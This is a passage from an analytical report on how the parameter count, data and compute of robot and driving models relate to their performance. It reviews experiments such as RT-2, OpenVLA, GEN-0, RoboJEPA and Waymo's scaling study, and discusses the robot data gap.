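Every model in the table with a published size is far smaller than frontier language models. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 53 times fewer parameters than GPT-4's reported total and 8 times fewer than its reported active count. But no system in the table has both a published size and a record of working for months without supervision; Waymo has the record but hasn't published a size. The public evidence therefore does not yet link any parameter count to proven autonomy in a bounded domain.

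The table also does not show that more general robots need more parameters. The systems that handle more varied situations are larger, but they are also newer, trained on more data and built on backbones that others designed for language and images. π0.7's backbone has 4 billion parameters because that is a standard size of Gemma 3, the Google model it started from. Physical Intelligence could choose among the sizes Google offered, but that choice does not show how many parameters household work requires.

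One way to look for the minimum size is to remove parameters from a working model until its performance drops. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) uses this approach to examine which parts of Alpamayo a smaller version has to keep for reasoning and for driving. The parts used for each are difficult to separate because each layer of the action head reads directly from the matching layer of the backbone. Removing a backbone layer that contributes little to the written explanation could therefore still damage the planned path. A successful cut would show that a smaller model is enough for Alpamayo's tasks, but it wouldn't establish the minimum.

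## Experiments that vary the size of a robot's model

Researchers can isolate the effect of model size by training one design at several sizes on the same data and testing every version on the same tasks. Comparing existing robots cannot do this, because they also differ in training data, sensors and tasks. Only a few groups have run experiments that vary model size alone, and their results seemed to conflict at first.

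### A larger model wins, then loses

*RT-2* (2023) describes a VLA that Google DeepMind made by training existing vision-language models on robot demonstrations from an office kitchen, mixed with the web images and text those models had already learned from. The developers then tested the robot with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were absent from the demonstrations. A version with 55 billion parameters succeeded 63% of the time and one with 5 billion succeeded 44% of the time, even though the smaller model was trained for more than three times as many steps.

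On familiar tasks, RT-1, an older robot model with 35 million parameters, succeeded 92% of the time, about as often as the 55-billion-parameter model (91%). On unfamiliar tasks, RT-1's success rate fell to 32%.

A third version of RT-2, built on a different backbone with 12 billion parameters, averaged 62% on unfamiliar tasks, the same as the largest model, which has 55 billion. The smaller model's backbone had already been trained on some robot images, which may have helped. On commands that require general knowledge, such as moving a can to a photo of a particular celebrity, the 55-billion model succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the 12-billion model and 17% for RT-1.

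A follow-up, *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), pooled demonstrations from many laboratories and trained RT-2-X, a version of RT-2, on data from nine kinds of robot arm. One test used unfamiliar objects and places, as before, and a second required skills that appeared only in a different robot's demonstrations.

| Parameters | Robot data | Images the model sees | Unfamiliar objects and places | Skills from another robot |
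|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | nine kinds of arm | current image only | 30% | 14.5% |
| 5 billion | nine kinds of arm | short history | 52% | 44.4% |
| 55 billion | one kind of robot | current image only | 62% | 27.3% |
| 55 billion | nine kinds of arm | current image only | 61% | 75.8% |

When both models had the same training data and saw only the current image, the larger one did far better on both tests. But giving the 5-billion-parameter model a short history of images produced about two-thirds of the same improvement on unfamiliar objects and places. For borrowed skills, data mattered at least as much as model size. The smaller model, with varied data and a history of images, scored 44%, while the larger model, with data from only one robot, scored 27%.

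The same study found that a network can be too small for its data. RT-1 scored 92% on its own robot's tasks after training on that robot's data alone, but 73% after training on the pooled data. The 55-billion-parameter model scored 91% after training on the pooled data. The developers concluded that RT-1's 35 million parameters were too few to fit data from so many different robots.

*OpenVLA* (2024) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters completed 70.6% of attempts on 17 tasks with one robot arm, while RT-2-X, which has 55 billion, completed 50.6%. On a second robot, the smaller model completed 85.0% and RT-2-X completed 78.3%, a difference within the margins of error.

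OpenVLA had several advantages besides its design. It trained on 970,000 demonstrations, compared with 350,000 for RT-2-X. It also combined two vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers for the rest of the model. One was good at recognising objects and the other at judging where they are.

OpenVLA's developers had also found a fault in one of the main datasets. Every demonstration began with a recorded command to do nothing, so models that learned from it often froze. The developers deleted those commands before training OpenVLA. They could not retrain RT-2-X, which belonged to Google, so they made it use its second most likely action instead of its first. That helped, but they thought retraining on the corrected data would have worked better.

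The scores by type of task fit this explanation. OpenVLA's largest lead was with objects of unfamiliar size and shape, where it scored 77% and RT-2-X scored 27%. On unfamiliar objects and instructions that depend more on general knowledge, RT-2-X led slightly, 39% to 36%, a difference of one success in 40 attempts.

The two results are therefore compatible. RT-2 compared model sizes with the data held fixed, and the larger model performed better. The OpenVLA comparison also changed the amount of data, the data cleaning and the vision encoder, and together these changes outweighed an eightfold difference in size, so it does not show that 7 billion parameters are better than 55 billion. OpenVLA did not test its own design with a larger backbone, for lack of compute.

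### GEN-0 and the limits of a small model

All these models learned from small datasets compared with those used to train language models. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company post from November 2025, describes an experiment with far more data. GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1, learned from 270,000 hours of people and robots handling real objects, 27 times as much as the robot data used to train π0.

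The company trained versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured how accurately each predicted the next action in a long task excluded from the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving. The 6-billion model kept improving with more training, and the 7-billion model did best.

Generalist compares the small model's behaviour to "ossification", a term from research on language models. A network has ossified when it has trained on so much data that further training hardly improves it, even though the new data contain more to learn. Its parameters have settled into values that fit the earlier data, leaving little capacity to learn anything else.

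The company calls the difference between its models a "phase transition", but an ordinary scaling law would also predict that a small model levels off. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the loss due to a model's limited size, A/Nᵃ, stays the same however much data the model gets, so more data helps little once the loss due to limited data is small. A phase transition would mean a sudden change at a particular size, and three sizes are too few to show one. If there is a threshold for this dataset, it could lie anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters.

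Generalist also fitted a law for data. It trained models on different amounts of general data, trained each of them further on particular tasks, and measured the error that remained:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next action on a given task, D is the number of recorded action sequences in the general data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as the data grows. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would reduce the error by 7%, and ten times the data would reduce it by 21%. Generalist used the law to predict how well a model would handle clothes after training on a billion action sequences, but the post does not give the fitted values of D_c or α, so nobody else can repeat the prediction.

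The law has no term for the number of parameters. Generalist says the law holds only for models that are large enough. It says it also has separate laws for model size, but it did not publish them. The law also has no term for error that more data cannot remove, so it predicts that the error falls to almost nothing with enough data. That is unlikely when a model learns from human demonstrations, because two people rarely fold a shirt in exactly the same way.

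More importantly for the question of size, the post does not say how many hours of data the 1-billion-parameter model had processed when it levelled off, or whether the company repeated any of the training runs. The tests on real robots varied the amount of data, not the number of parameters. Robots succeeded more often with a larger amount of general data, and success rates reached 99% in some cases. But the only evidence that 1 billion parameters are too few is prediction error on one task.

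Still, the result fits the earlier one from Google. A network of 35 million parameters was too small for data from nine kinds of arm, and one of 1 billion was too small for a much larger and more varied collection. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, never learned to accurately predict the actions in one especially varied dataset. Its developers suspected that it needed either a larger share of that data or more parameters. Robot models, like language models, probably need more parameters when what they have to learn is more varied. If so, today's small robot models may be adequate partly because their datasets are small.

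Generalist sees a link to Moravec's paradox because language models ossify at around 10 million parameters, while its robot model ossified at around 1 billion. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of model learn from different amounts and types of data, and a robot's network may need more parameters simply because it processes video from several cameras.

### From 2 billion to 552 billion parameters

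Yu and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. They compared six backbones: five dense models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 families, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters. They kept each backbone's parameters fixed and trained a new action head on its internal features. Each action head had the same design and starting values and learned from the same demonstrations.

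The action head read these features from about halfway through each backbone, and the later layers never ran. If parameters are spread evenly over the layers, each policy used about half of its backbone's stated parameters. The reduction is similar for all the models, so the ratios between their sizes change little.

Four of the tests took place in simulation. LIBERO is a set of tabletop tasks, and its Goal suite tests whether the robot follows the instruction. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings in those tasks, and the robot gets no further training. RoboCasa tests the robot in unfamiliar kitchens, and DexJoCo requires two robot hands to work together.

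| Test | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average of four suites | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 5 demonstrations per task | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 50 demonstrations per task | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 23.3% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 45.1% |
| RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task | 42.8% | 45.6% | 43.3% | 54.9% |
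| DexJoCo, varied objects | 37.1% | 38.1% | 38.1% | 42.1% |

The 32-billion figures for RoboCasa and DexJoCo come from Qwen3-VL, and the other figures for 2 to 32 billion from Cosmos-Reason2.

The largest model, with 552 billion parameters, had the highest score on every test in the table, and its lead was greatest when demonstrations were scarce or conditions had changed. With five demonstrations per task on LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded almost twice as often as the 2-billion model, a lead of 38 points. With fifty, the lead shrank to 10 points, and the 32-billion model matched the largest. The 552-billion model did slightly better with ten demonstrations (87.8%) than the 2-billion model did with fifty.

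The gap with five demonstrations depends heavily on how long the models train. The table shows results after 5,000 training steps. When Yu and colleagues trained the 2-billion model for 40,000 steps on the same five demonstrations, it reached 69.6% on LIBERO-Goal, while the 552-billion model stayed at about 77%. The larger model's early advantage on LIBERO-Goal therefore came mostly from learning faster. A larger gap remained on LIBERO-Long, where each task chains several actions together. After 20,000 training steps, the 552-billion model succeeded 71.8% of the time and the 2-billion model 50.6%.

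They also tested three policies on a real two-armed robot. One arm had to pick up a phone charger and pass it to the other, which had to plug it into a power strip. With the charger near its usual position, the policy with the 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the one with the 552-billion-parameter backbone in 9 of 10. All the failures happened while the robot was trying to insert the plug. The larger backbone's advantage is surprising if large models help mainly with understanding instructions, because inserting a plug requires accurate perception and movement but very little language.

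The robot was still fast enough to be practical with the 552-billion-parameter backbone, partly because of the model's mixture-of-experts design. The model took 216 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 115 for the 2-billion-parameter model. But it ran on four Nvidia H200 chips in a server, while each of the smaller models needed one.

### Whether size caused the improvement

If extra parameters were responsible, scores should also rise between 2 and 32 billion parameters. They do on LIBERO, but on RoboCasa all four of the smaller models scored between 43% and 46%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model did slightly worse than the 2-billion one. On LIBERO-PRO the results differ by model family. Qwen3-VL fell from 29.3% at 2 billion parameters to 22.8% at 32 billion, while Cosmos-Reason2 rose from 23.3% at 2 billion to 31.3% at 8 billion and then stayed about level. On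 both RoboCasa and LIBERO-PRO, the largest jump comes with the last model, which differs from the others in much more than size.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes from a different developer than the other models, had different training data, and is a mixture of experts rather than a dense model. It also turned each observation into 568 tokens, compared with 212 for the smaller models, so the action head may have received a more detailed description of the scene. Yu and colleagues did not test how much the extra tokens contributed. *OpenVLA* found no benefit from higher-resolution images, which produce more tokens, but its tasks required less precision than inserting a plug.

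It is also unclear which parameter count is relevant. The paper gives only the total for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If the model uses 5 to 15% of its parameters for each token, like the mixtures of experts described earlier, 28 to 83 billion are active. By that measure it is 0.9 to 2.6 times the size of the 32-billion-parameter dense models, rather than 17 times. A large improvement over those models would then come more from what the model has stored, or how it was trained, than from computation per token.

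A cleaner experiment would use one family of models, with the same training data and the same number of input tokens, at sizes from 2 billion to several hundred billion parameters. It would also train each policy more than once. Each policy here was trained only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. On LIBERO-Goal, for example, the largest model scored 97.6% with 25 demonstrations and 95.4% with 50, although more demonstrations should not make it worse.

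The charger experiment is also too small to settle the matter. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as 4 versus 9 successes out of 10 would occur about 6% of the time, by a two-sided Fisher's exact test. In another 15 attempts each, with the charger or power strip moved, the policies succeeded 5 and 8 times. Combining all 25 attempts per policy lowers the probability to just under 5%. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

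The third policy in the test suggests that the task may not need a huge backbone. It used the backbone of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, which has about 3 billion parameters and had already trained on a large amount of robot data. With the same new action head, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts in the usual position and 7 of 15 in the others, one fewer in each case than the 552-billion-parameter model. Earlier robot training made up for nearly all of the effect of a 180-fold difference in size on success rates, though the largest model inserted the plug faster, in a median of 58 seconds compared with 81.

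The charger results also make the prediction error of GEN-0's 1-billion-parameter model an uncertain guide to how often a robot using it would fail. The policies with 2 and 552 billion parameters predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations almost equally well, with average errors of 0.0095 and 0.0094, but in the real-robot test one succeeded more than twice as often as the other. An average over a whole task can hide errors in the few moments that decide whether a plug goes in.

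### Whether a better backbone makes a better robot

A pretrained backbone adds knowledge as well as parameters, and some experiments separate the two by keeping the size fixed. When RT-2's developers trained the 5-billion-parameter version from random starting values, without pretraining on images or text, its success on unfamiliar tasks fell from 44% to 9%. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports a similar loss in a newer model that learns to predict both its actions and what the scene will look like next. The model scored 97.45% on LIBERO with a pretrained visual backbone and 71.15% with the same backbone set to random values.

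It would be natural to expect that a backbone that is better at answering questions about images also makes a better robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this with nine backbones. They gave each one a very small action head, adding less than 1% to its parameters, and trained the whole model on robot demonstrations. These are the results for one family of models and for Kosmos-2, the smallest in the study:

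| Backbone | Parameters | Calvin: tasks completed in a row, out of 5 | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion, about 3 billion active | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

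The scores do not rise steadily with size on any of the three tests. Backbones that were better at answering questions about images also tended to do better on Calvin, which tests the robot in a scene it has not seen, but this skill had no apparent connection with scores on the other two tests. Kosmos-2 did badly on Calvin but had the highest SimplerEnv score of the nine backbones. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts, so gaps of ten points may be due to chance. All the tests were simulated. Yu and colleagues, who used a different method with frozen backbones, also found little benefit from size within the Qwen3-VL family on RoboCasa.

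More specialised training did not help either. Zhang and colleagues trained backbones to answer questions about robots, distances and where to point, then turned them into robot policies. One type of training raised a model's score on the corresponding test by 60%, but none of the resulting policies beat the one built on the original backbone, and most did slightly worse.

A few comparisons favour a better backbone. OpenVLA's developers tried two early vision-language models, which performed about equally with one object on the table. With several objects, the policy built on the better model succeeded 35 percentage points more often, because it was more likely to go for the object named in the instruction. A more capable backbone seems to help more when the robot has to work out what a person wants than when the movement is difficult.

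*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) also reported mixed results after comparing three backbones on real robots. Larger backbones were not consistently better. Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt, so the paper used PaliGemma2 for the rest of its work. The models' general ability would not have predicted this, since Gemma 4 is the newer of the two Google models.

One likely explanation is that robots depend more on the part of the backbone that processes images than on the part that processes language. Zhang and colleagues froze the vision encoder of a model with 8.3 billion parameters and trained the other 7.6 billion. Its success rate on SimplerEnv fell from 47% to 26%, well below the 48% of a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained in full. Freezing the parameters that represent words had almost no effect. When OpenVLA's developers froze its vision encoder, its success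 rate on a real robot arm fell from 70% to 47%.

The vision encoder appears to lack information that movement requires, such as exactly where an object's edge is. In another test, Zhang and colleagues first taught a backbone to predict the movements in recordings from a real robot, then froze its vision encoder and trained the backbone as a policy. Success rose from 28% to 46% when the first stage had changed the encoder, but stayed at 28% when it had changed only the language part.

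This makes the comparison of frozen backbones harder to interpret. The vision encoders in small robot models normally change during training, but Yu and colleagues froze theirs. The 552-billion-parameter model may have scored higher because its features were more useful without adjustment. Yu and colleagues cite a published LIBERO average of 94.2% for π0, which has about 3 billion parameters and learned from robot data throughout. That is slightly above the scores of their frozen 32-billion-parameter models and two points below that of the 552-billion-parameter one.

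Where the extra parameters go also matters. The 3.8-billion and 8.3-billion models both have vision encoders of about 0.7 billion parameters, so almost all the growth is in the language part, and their robot scores are nearly the same. In the 55-billion RT-2, the vision encoder alone has 22 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the entire 5-billion version. This difference may explain why size helped a lot in Google's experiment but little in later ones. However, OpenVLA did well with a vision encoder of just 0.6 billion parameters, so tasks of that kind do not require an enormous one.

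## What robot performance gains from parameters, data and compute

The previous experiments suggest that a robot's network can be too small for its data. The right size depends on how much data and training compute its developers have, so the experiments don't establish it. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Researchers have since looked for similar rules in video games, driving and robot arms.

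### How to split compute between parameters and data

The usual method is to train models of many sizes and find which size reaches the lowest loss at each compute budget. The best number of parameters N and the best amount of data D then grow with the training compute C:

N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ

The exponents a and b add up to about 1, because compute is roughly 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule corresponds to a = b = 0.5, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

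Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, fitted these exponents to models trained on 8.6 years of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a fast team-fighting game. Some models learned to imitate players by predicting their next action, while others, called world models, learned to predict the next image. They checked their conclusions on 14 days of recordings from a robot arm. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, fitted them for driving models, using data from Waymo.

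| What the model learned | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Growth with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times the parameters, 10 times the data |
| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.51 | 10 times the parameters, 10 times the data |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.37 | 17 times the parameters, 5 times the data |
| Imitation, 540 tokens per image | 0.32 | 0.68 | 4 times the parameters, 23 times the data |
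| Imitation, one list of numbers per image | 0.66 | 0.34 | 21 times the parameters, 5 times the data |
| Driving | 0.63 | about 0.42 | 18 times the parameters, 7 times the data |

Baniodeh and colleagues found that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, and the data exponent for driving follows from this.

All these tasks follow a law of the same form as the language-model law, but with different numbers. A world model that receives each image as 256 tokens follows almost the same rule as a language model. With a different tokenizer, the software that cuts images into tokens, the best split between parameters and data shifts towards parameters. For imitation, the best split favours data when each image arrives as 540 tokens, and parameters when a small network first condenses the image into a single list of numbers. One likely reason is that an imitation model learns only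 from the player's actions, so most of the computation on the 540 image tokens produces no direct feedback.

Part of the contrast comes from the fitting method. Pearce and colleagues prefer to read the exponents off the best models at each compute budget, which gave 0.66 for imitation with condensed images. Fitting a formula for the loss to all the training runs gave 0.47 for the same models. Only this second method worked for imitation with 540 tokens, because the small models were still improving when training ended. It gave 0.32, which is much closer to the 0.47 found by the same method than to 0.66.

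These differences greatly affect forecasts. If a robot model with 1 billion parameters is the best size for today's budget and compute then grows 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.32 implies a future model with 19 billion parameters, while an exponent of 0.66 implies 440 billion. Forecasters therefore can't determine the size of future robot models from the exponent for language models, or even from the exponent for a different kind of robot model.

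All these laws describe prediction error, which may not track how often a robot completes its task. In the charger experiment of Yu and colleagues, two policies with nearly equal prediction error had very different success rates. Pearce and colleagues argue that such mismatches arise when models train repeatedly on a small dataset. They reanalysed results from Atari games and the game NetHack in which models never saw the same data twice, and found that lower prediction error went with higher scores, with correlations stronger than −0.94. This supports using prediction error as a guide when data are plentiful. Robot developers rarely have that much data, and these games don't require physical precision, such as aligning a plug with a socket to within a millimetre.

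### Driving models are smaller for the same compute

The most direct comparison between acting and language comes from Waymo, where Baniodeh and colleagues trained driving models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They found that at the same training compute, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model. If that ratio held at the training compute of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, the matching driving model would have about 1.4 billion parameters.

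For driving, a fixed compute budget goes further with a small model and many examples than with a large model and few. This may be partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to process a great deal of it to learn the rare situations.

The optimal size of a driving model grows faster with compute than that of a language model, with an exponent of 0.63 instead of 0.50, so the gap should narrow. But closing a 50-fold gap at that rate would take about ten trillion times more compute.

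The network in this study performed an easier task than a whole self-driving system does. Other software supplied a map of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the recent positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the network did not process camera images. It used five seconds of this history to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The 50-fold ratio therefore applies to deciding how to move once the scene is known, and leaves out the additional parameters needed to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image.

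Within those limits, models with lower prediction loss also drove better in simulation, where the car's choices affect what happens next. A small model could match a larger one if it generated many possible futures and software grouped them into a few likely ones. Beyond a certain amount of computation, however, the larger model needed less computation to get the same result.

Extra parameters help only when there is enough data to train them. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports the same pattern for a smaller driving model trained on Waymo's public dataset. Enlarging the model gave significant gains once the training set was larger too, though only within a certain range of sizes.

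### A robot world model at eight sizes

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed scaling law for robots that handle objects. RoboJEPA is a world model from Meta, trained at eight sizes from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. The data came from 23 public collections covering 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours of recorded robot movement.

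In RoboJEPA, an existing vision encoder turns each camera image into features, lists of numbers that describe each part of the picture. A second network, the predictor, estimates how those features will change if the robot takes a given action, without generating images of the future. To set a task, an operator supplies one picture of the finished result, and the planning software searches for movements whose predicted features match the features of that picture.

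This search needs a lot of computation. On the real robot, the software evaluated 4,096 five-step sequences and refined them over 10 to 15 rounds, which required 200,000 to 300,000 predictions per plan. With the largest model, computing a plan took several seconds on several chips.

The stated sizes count only the predictor, not the vision encoder, which has about 2 billion parameters and is the same in all eight versions. With the encoder included, the systems range from about 2 billion to about 10 billion parameters, a factor of five, compared with almost 400 for the predictor alone. The results show how large a predictor a robot needs once it has a good vision encoder.

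The error of an ordinary scaling law falls with a fixed exponent. Zholus and colleagues found a better fit with an exponent that changes as compute grows:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the average error in the predicted features over nine steps into the future, and C is training compute. E is the error that remains however much compute the developers add. A, α and γ are constants they fitted to the results. The exponent depends on ln C and falls as compute grows, so the error above E shrinks faster when compute is high than when it is low.

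For recordings of a real robot arm, the fit gives E = 0.218, A = 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. The ordinary law, fitted to the same models, has a lower floor of 0.182. The two laws give these predictions:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error by the new law | Part of it above the floor | Error by the ordinary law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.288 | 0.070 | 0.286 |
| 10²¹ | 0.256 | 0.038 | 0.255 |
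| 10²² | 0.234 | 0.016 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | 0.223 | 0.005 | 0.219 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.219 | 0.001 | 0.208 |

The two laws give similar predictions up to 10²² FLOP and then diverge. For another tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²³ FLOP, the ordinary law still predicts a worthwhile gain, while the new one predicts almost none.

To choose between them, the developers fitted each law to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The new law was off by an average of 0.0006 for the real arm and 0.0014 in simulated kitchens, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the ordinary law. This is good evidence that a robot model's error can be predicted well beyond the sizes used for the fit. The test slightly favors the new law, though, because the developers chose it from four candidates for doing best on these two models. Predicting the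 error of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be a fairer test.

### Which abilities appeared, and when

In the simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in order of difficulty as training compute rose:

- Moving the gripper to a given position took about 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Doing so while holding an object took about 3 × 10²⁰. Predictors with 50 to 100 million parameters could manage both of these tasks.
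- Moving around an obstacle began to work at about 10²¹ and levelled off at about 10²².
- Pushing an object towards a target took about 10²². No model succeeded with less, and the models that succeeded had 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters.

Even the threshold for pushing is only about one two-thousandth of GPT-4's reported training compute, but the tasks are simple. A push counted as a success if the object moved towards its target, and no task on the list is nearly as hard as folding laundry.

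More compute helped with the two harder tasks only after Zholus and colleagues changed the training method. They first trained the models to predict two steps ahead from their own earlier predictions. With this method, smaller models often beat larger ones on the obstacle task, and a 300-million-parameter model did better than one with 1 billion. When they extended the predictions to ten steps in the last phase of training, scores rose steadily with compute. An experiment may therefore find no benefit from size because its training method prevents larger models from using their capacity.

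The vision encoder mattered in a similar way. With an older encoder, the predictor often failed to train beyond a certain size. A newer encoder recognises what is in an image about equally well, but is much better at marking the outlines of objects and judging distances. The developers suspect that a robot world model needs this spatial detail to get larger. Their suspicion fits the earlier finding that small VLAs do badly when their vision encoder cannot adapt to robot data.

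The developers also tested all eight sizes on a real robot arm, with no extra training for the tasks:

| Parameters in the predictor | Grasp an object | Lift it and hold on | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
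| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Grasping and lifting clearly improved with size. Small predictors approached objects smoothly but controlled the gripper poorly and rarely recovered from a bad approach, while larger ones could try again. Pick and place improved much less, and the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from about 30 attempts, so the difference between 17% and 27% could easily be due to chance. The larger predictors also had more training compute, so the table doesn't separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

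Even the largest model succeeds at a single grasp only 67% of the time, far below the standard of about 99% for a single skill. The comparison with an existing VLA also suggests that data matters. π0.5, which has about 3 billion parameters, succeeded at pick and place 53% of the time but never completed the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" is rare in its tuning data. They caution that the two systems are not directly comparable, because π0.5 received written instructions and RoboJEPA received a picture.

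### How close RoboJEPA is to the limit of its data

At the largest budget, RoboJEPA's error is within about 3% of the fitted floor. The developers conclude that further progress will probably require more, and more varied, robot data, not just more parameters. The general formula predicts this once the penalty for limited size is small.

The longer-range training described above lowered the error floor without any new data, so some of the supposedly permanent error came from the training method. The frozen encoder may have caused another part. The paper is inconsistent about how many times the models were trained on the same data. Its conclusion attributes the near-saturation to repeated passes over a fixed collection, but an appendix describes the runs as a single pass. If there was only one pass, a shortage of data would be a weaker explanation for the near-saturation.

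### What an average over many studies can establish

Other researchers have tried to get a general answer by pooling published results. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and extracted every case in which someone had varied a model's data, parameters or compute and measured its success rate. They fitted a separate curve to each case. For parameters the curve was

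failure rate = (B/N)^β + E

with matching formulas for data and compute. A larger exponent β means that failures fall faster as the model grows. From the exponents one can work out how much more of each input it takes to halve the failure rate, for example from 10% to 5%, if the floor E is zero.

| Input | Number of curves | Median exponent | Increase that halves failures | The same, using the mean exponent |
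|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.217 | 24 times | 12 times |
| Parameters | 34 | 0.172 | 56 times | 17 times |
| Compute | 24 | 0.105 | 736 times | 136 times |

By these figures, more data helps more than the same increase in parameters, but neither seems to be enough alone. The median of the best success rates in the studies was 70%. Raising that to 99% means cutting failures thirtyfold, which at the median exponents would take 6 million times the data or nearly 400 million times the parameters. Generalist reports 99% success on three tasks with GEN-1 without increases anywhere near that large, so developers evidently have other ways to make a narrow task reliable, such as practice on the task itself.

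Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance, because the exponents for language are smaller, at about 0.05 to 0.1. That comparison is weak because the language exponents describe errors in predicting text, while the robot exponents describe failed tasks. A small improvement in prediction can be enough for a robot to succeed at a task it previously failed.

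The averages have other problems:

- The curves come from unlike tasks, robots and kinds of model, so the average may not describe any of them. For parameters, merely using the mean in place of the median changes the increase needed to halve failures from 56 times to 17 times.
- Many curves have very few points. The formula has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through three points that fall with diminishing returns, whatever the true relationship is.
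- The averages cover only exponents that indicate steady improvement with diminishing returns. This leaves out about a fifth of the curves for parameters and a tenth of those for data.
- All the compute curves come from one paper, whose training runs used at most 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than the smallest RoboJEPA run, and about a tenth of what RoboJEPA needed to move its gripper to a given position.

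The average data exponent was 0.389 for tasks and objects that were in the training data and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. At those rates, halving the failure rate would take about 6 times the data in familiar situations and nearly 90 times in unfamiliar ones. The averages come from only 15 and 27 curves, but it is plausible that unfamiliar situations require more data. Open-ended work consists largely of such situations, so it probably needs far more data than a single skill. For parameters, there are only two curves of each kind, which is too few to compare.

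### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortage of robot data a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model. A typical large model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night.

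Robot datasets are much shorter by this measure. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-VLA on one of the larger published datasets, about 20,000 hours of people steering nine kinds of two-armed robot. Some companies report far more hours, mostly from recording people instead of robots. Dyna-2, a Dyna Robotics model that Zholus and colleagues mention, has the longest recording in the table.

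| Training data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, robot movement | 6,692 | 0.8 |
| π0, robot data | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| LingBot-VLA, robot data | about 20,000 | 2.3 |
| GEN-0, people and robots handling objects | 270,000 | 31 |
| Waymo's study, human driving | 447,000 | 51 |
| GEN-1, people wearing sensors | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna-2, video of people and robots | 1 million | 114 |

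Measured in years, the gap is about 40,000-fold for LingBot-VLA and 900-fold for Dyna-2. But an hour of video can yield far more tokens than an hour of reading. A person reads about 19,000 tokens in an hour. RoboJEPA turns one small camera image into 300 tokens, so at five images a second, an hour of video becomes 5.4 million tokens. By that count, Dyna-2's million hours would be more than 5 trillion tokens, within a factor of three of GPT-4's reported training data.

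That overstates the value of the video, because consecutive images are nearly identical and many recordings show the same few actions. Neither measure captures how many different situations the data contain, which matters most for unfamiliar work. The gap is real, but the figure of 100,000 years is a poor guide to how much robot data would be enough, because a household robot does not have to learn the equivalent of everything ever written.

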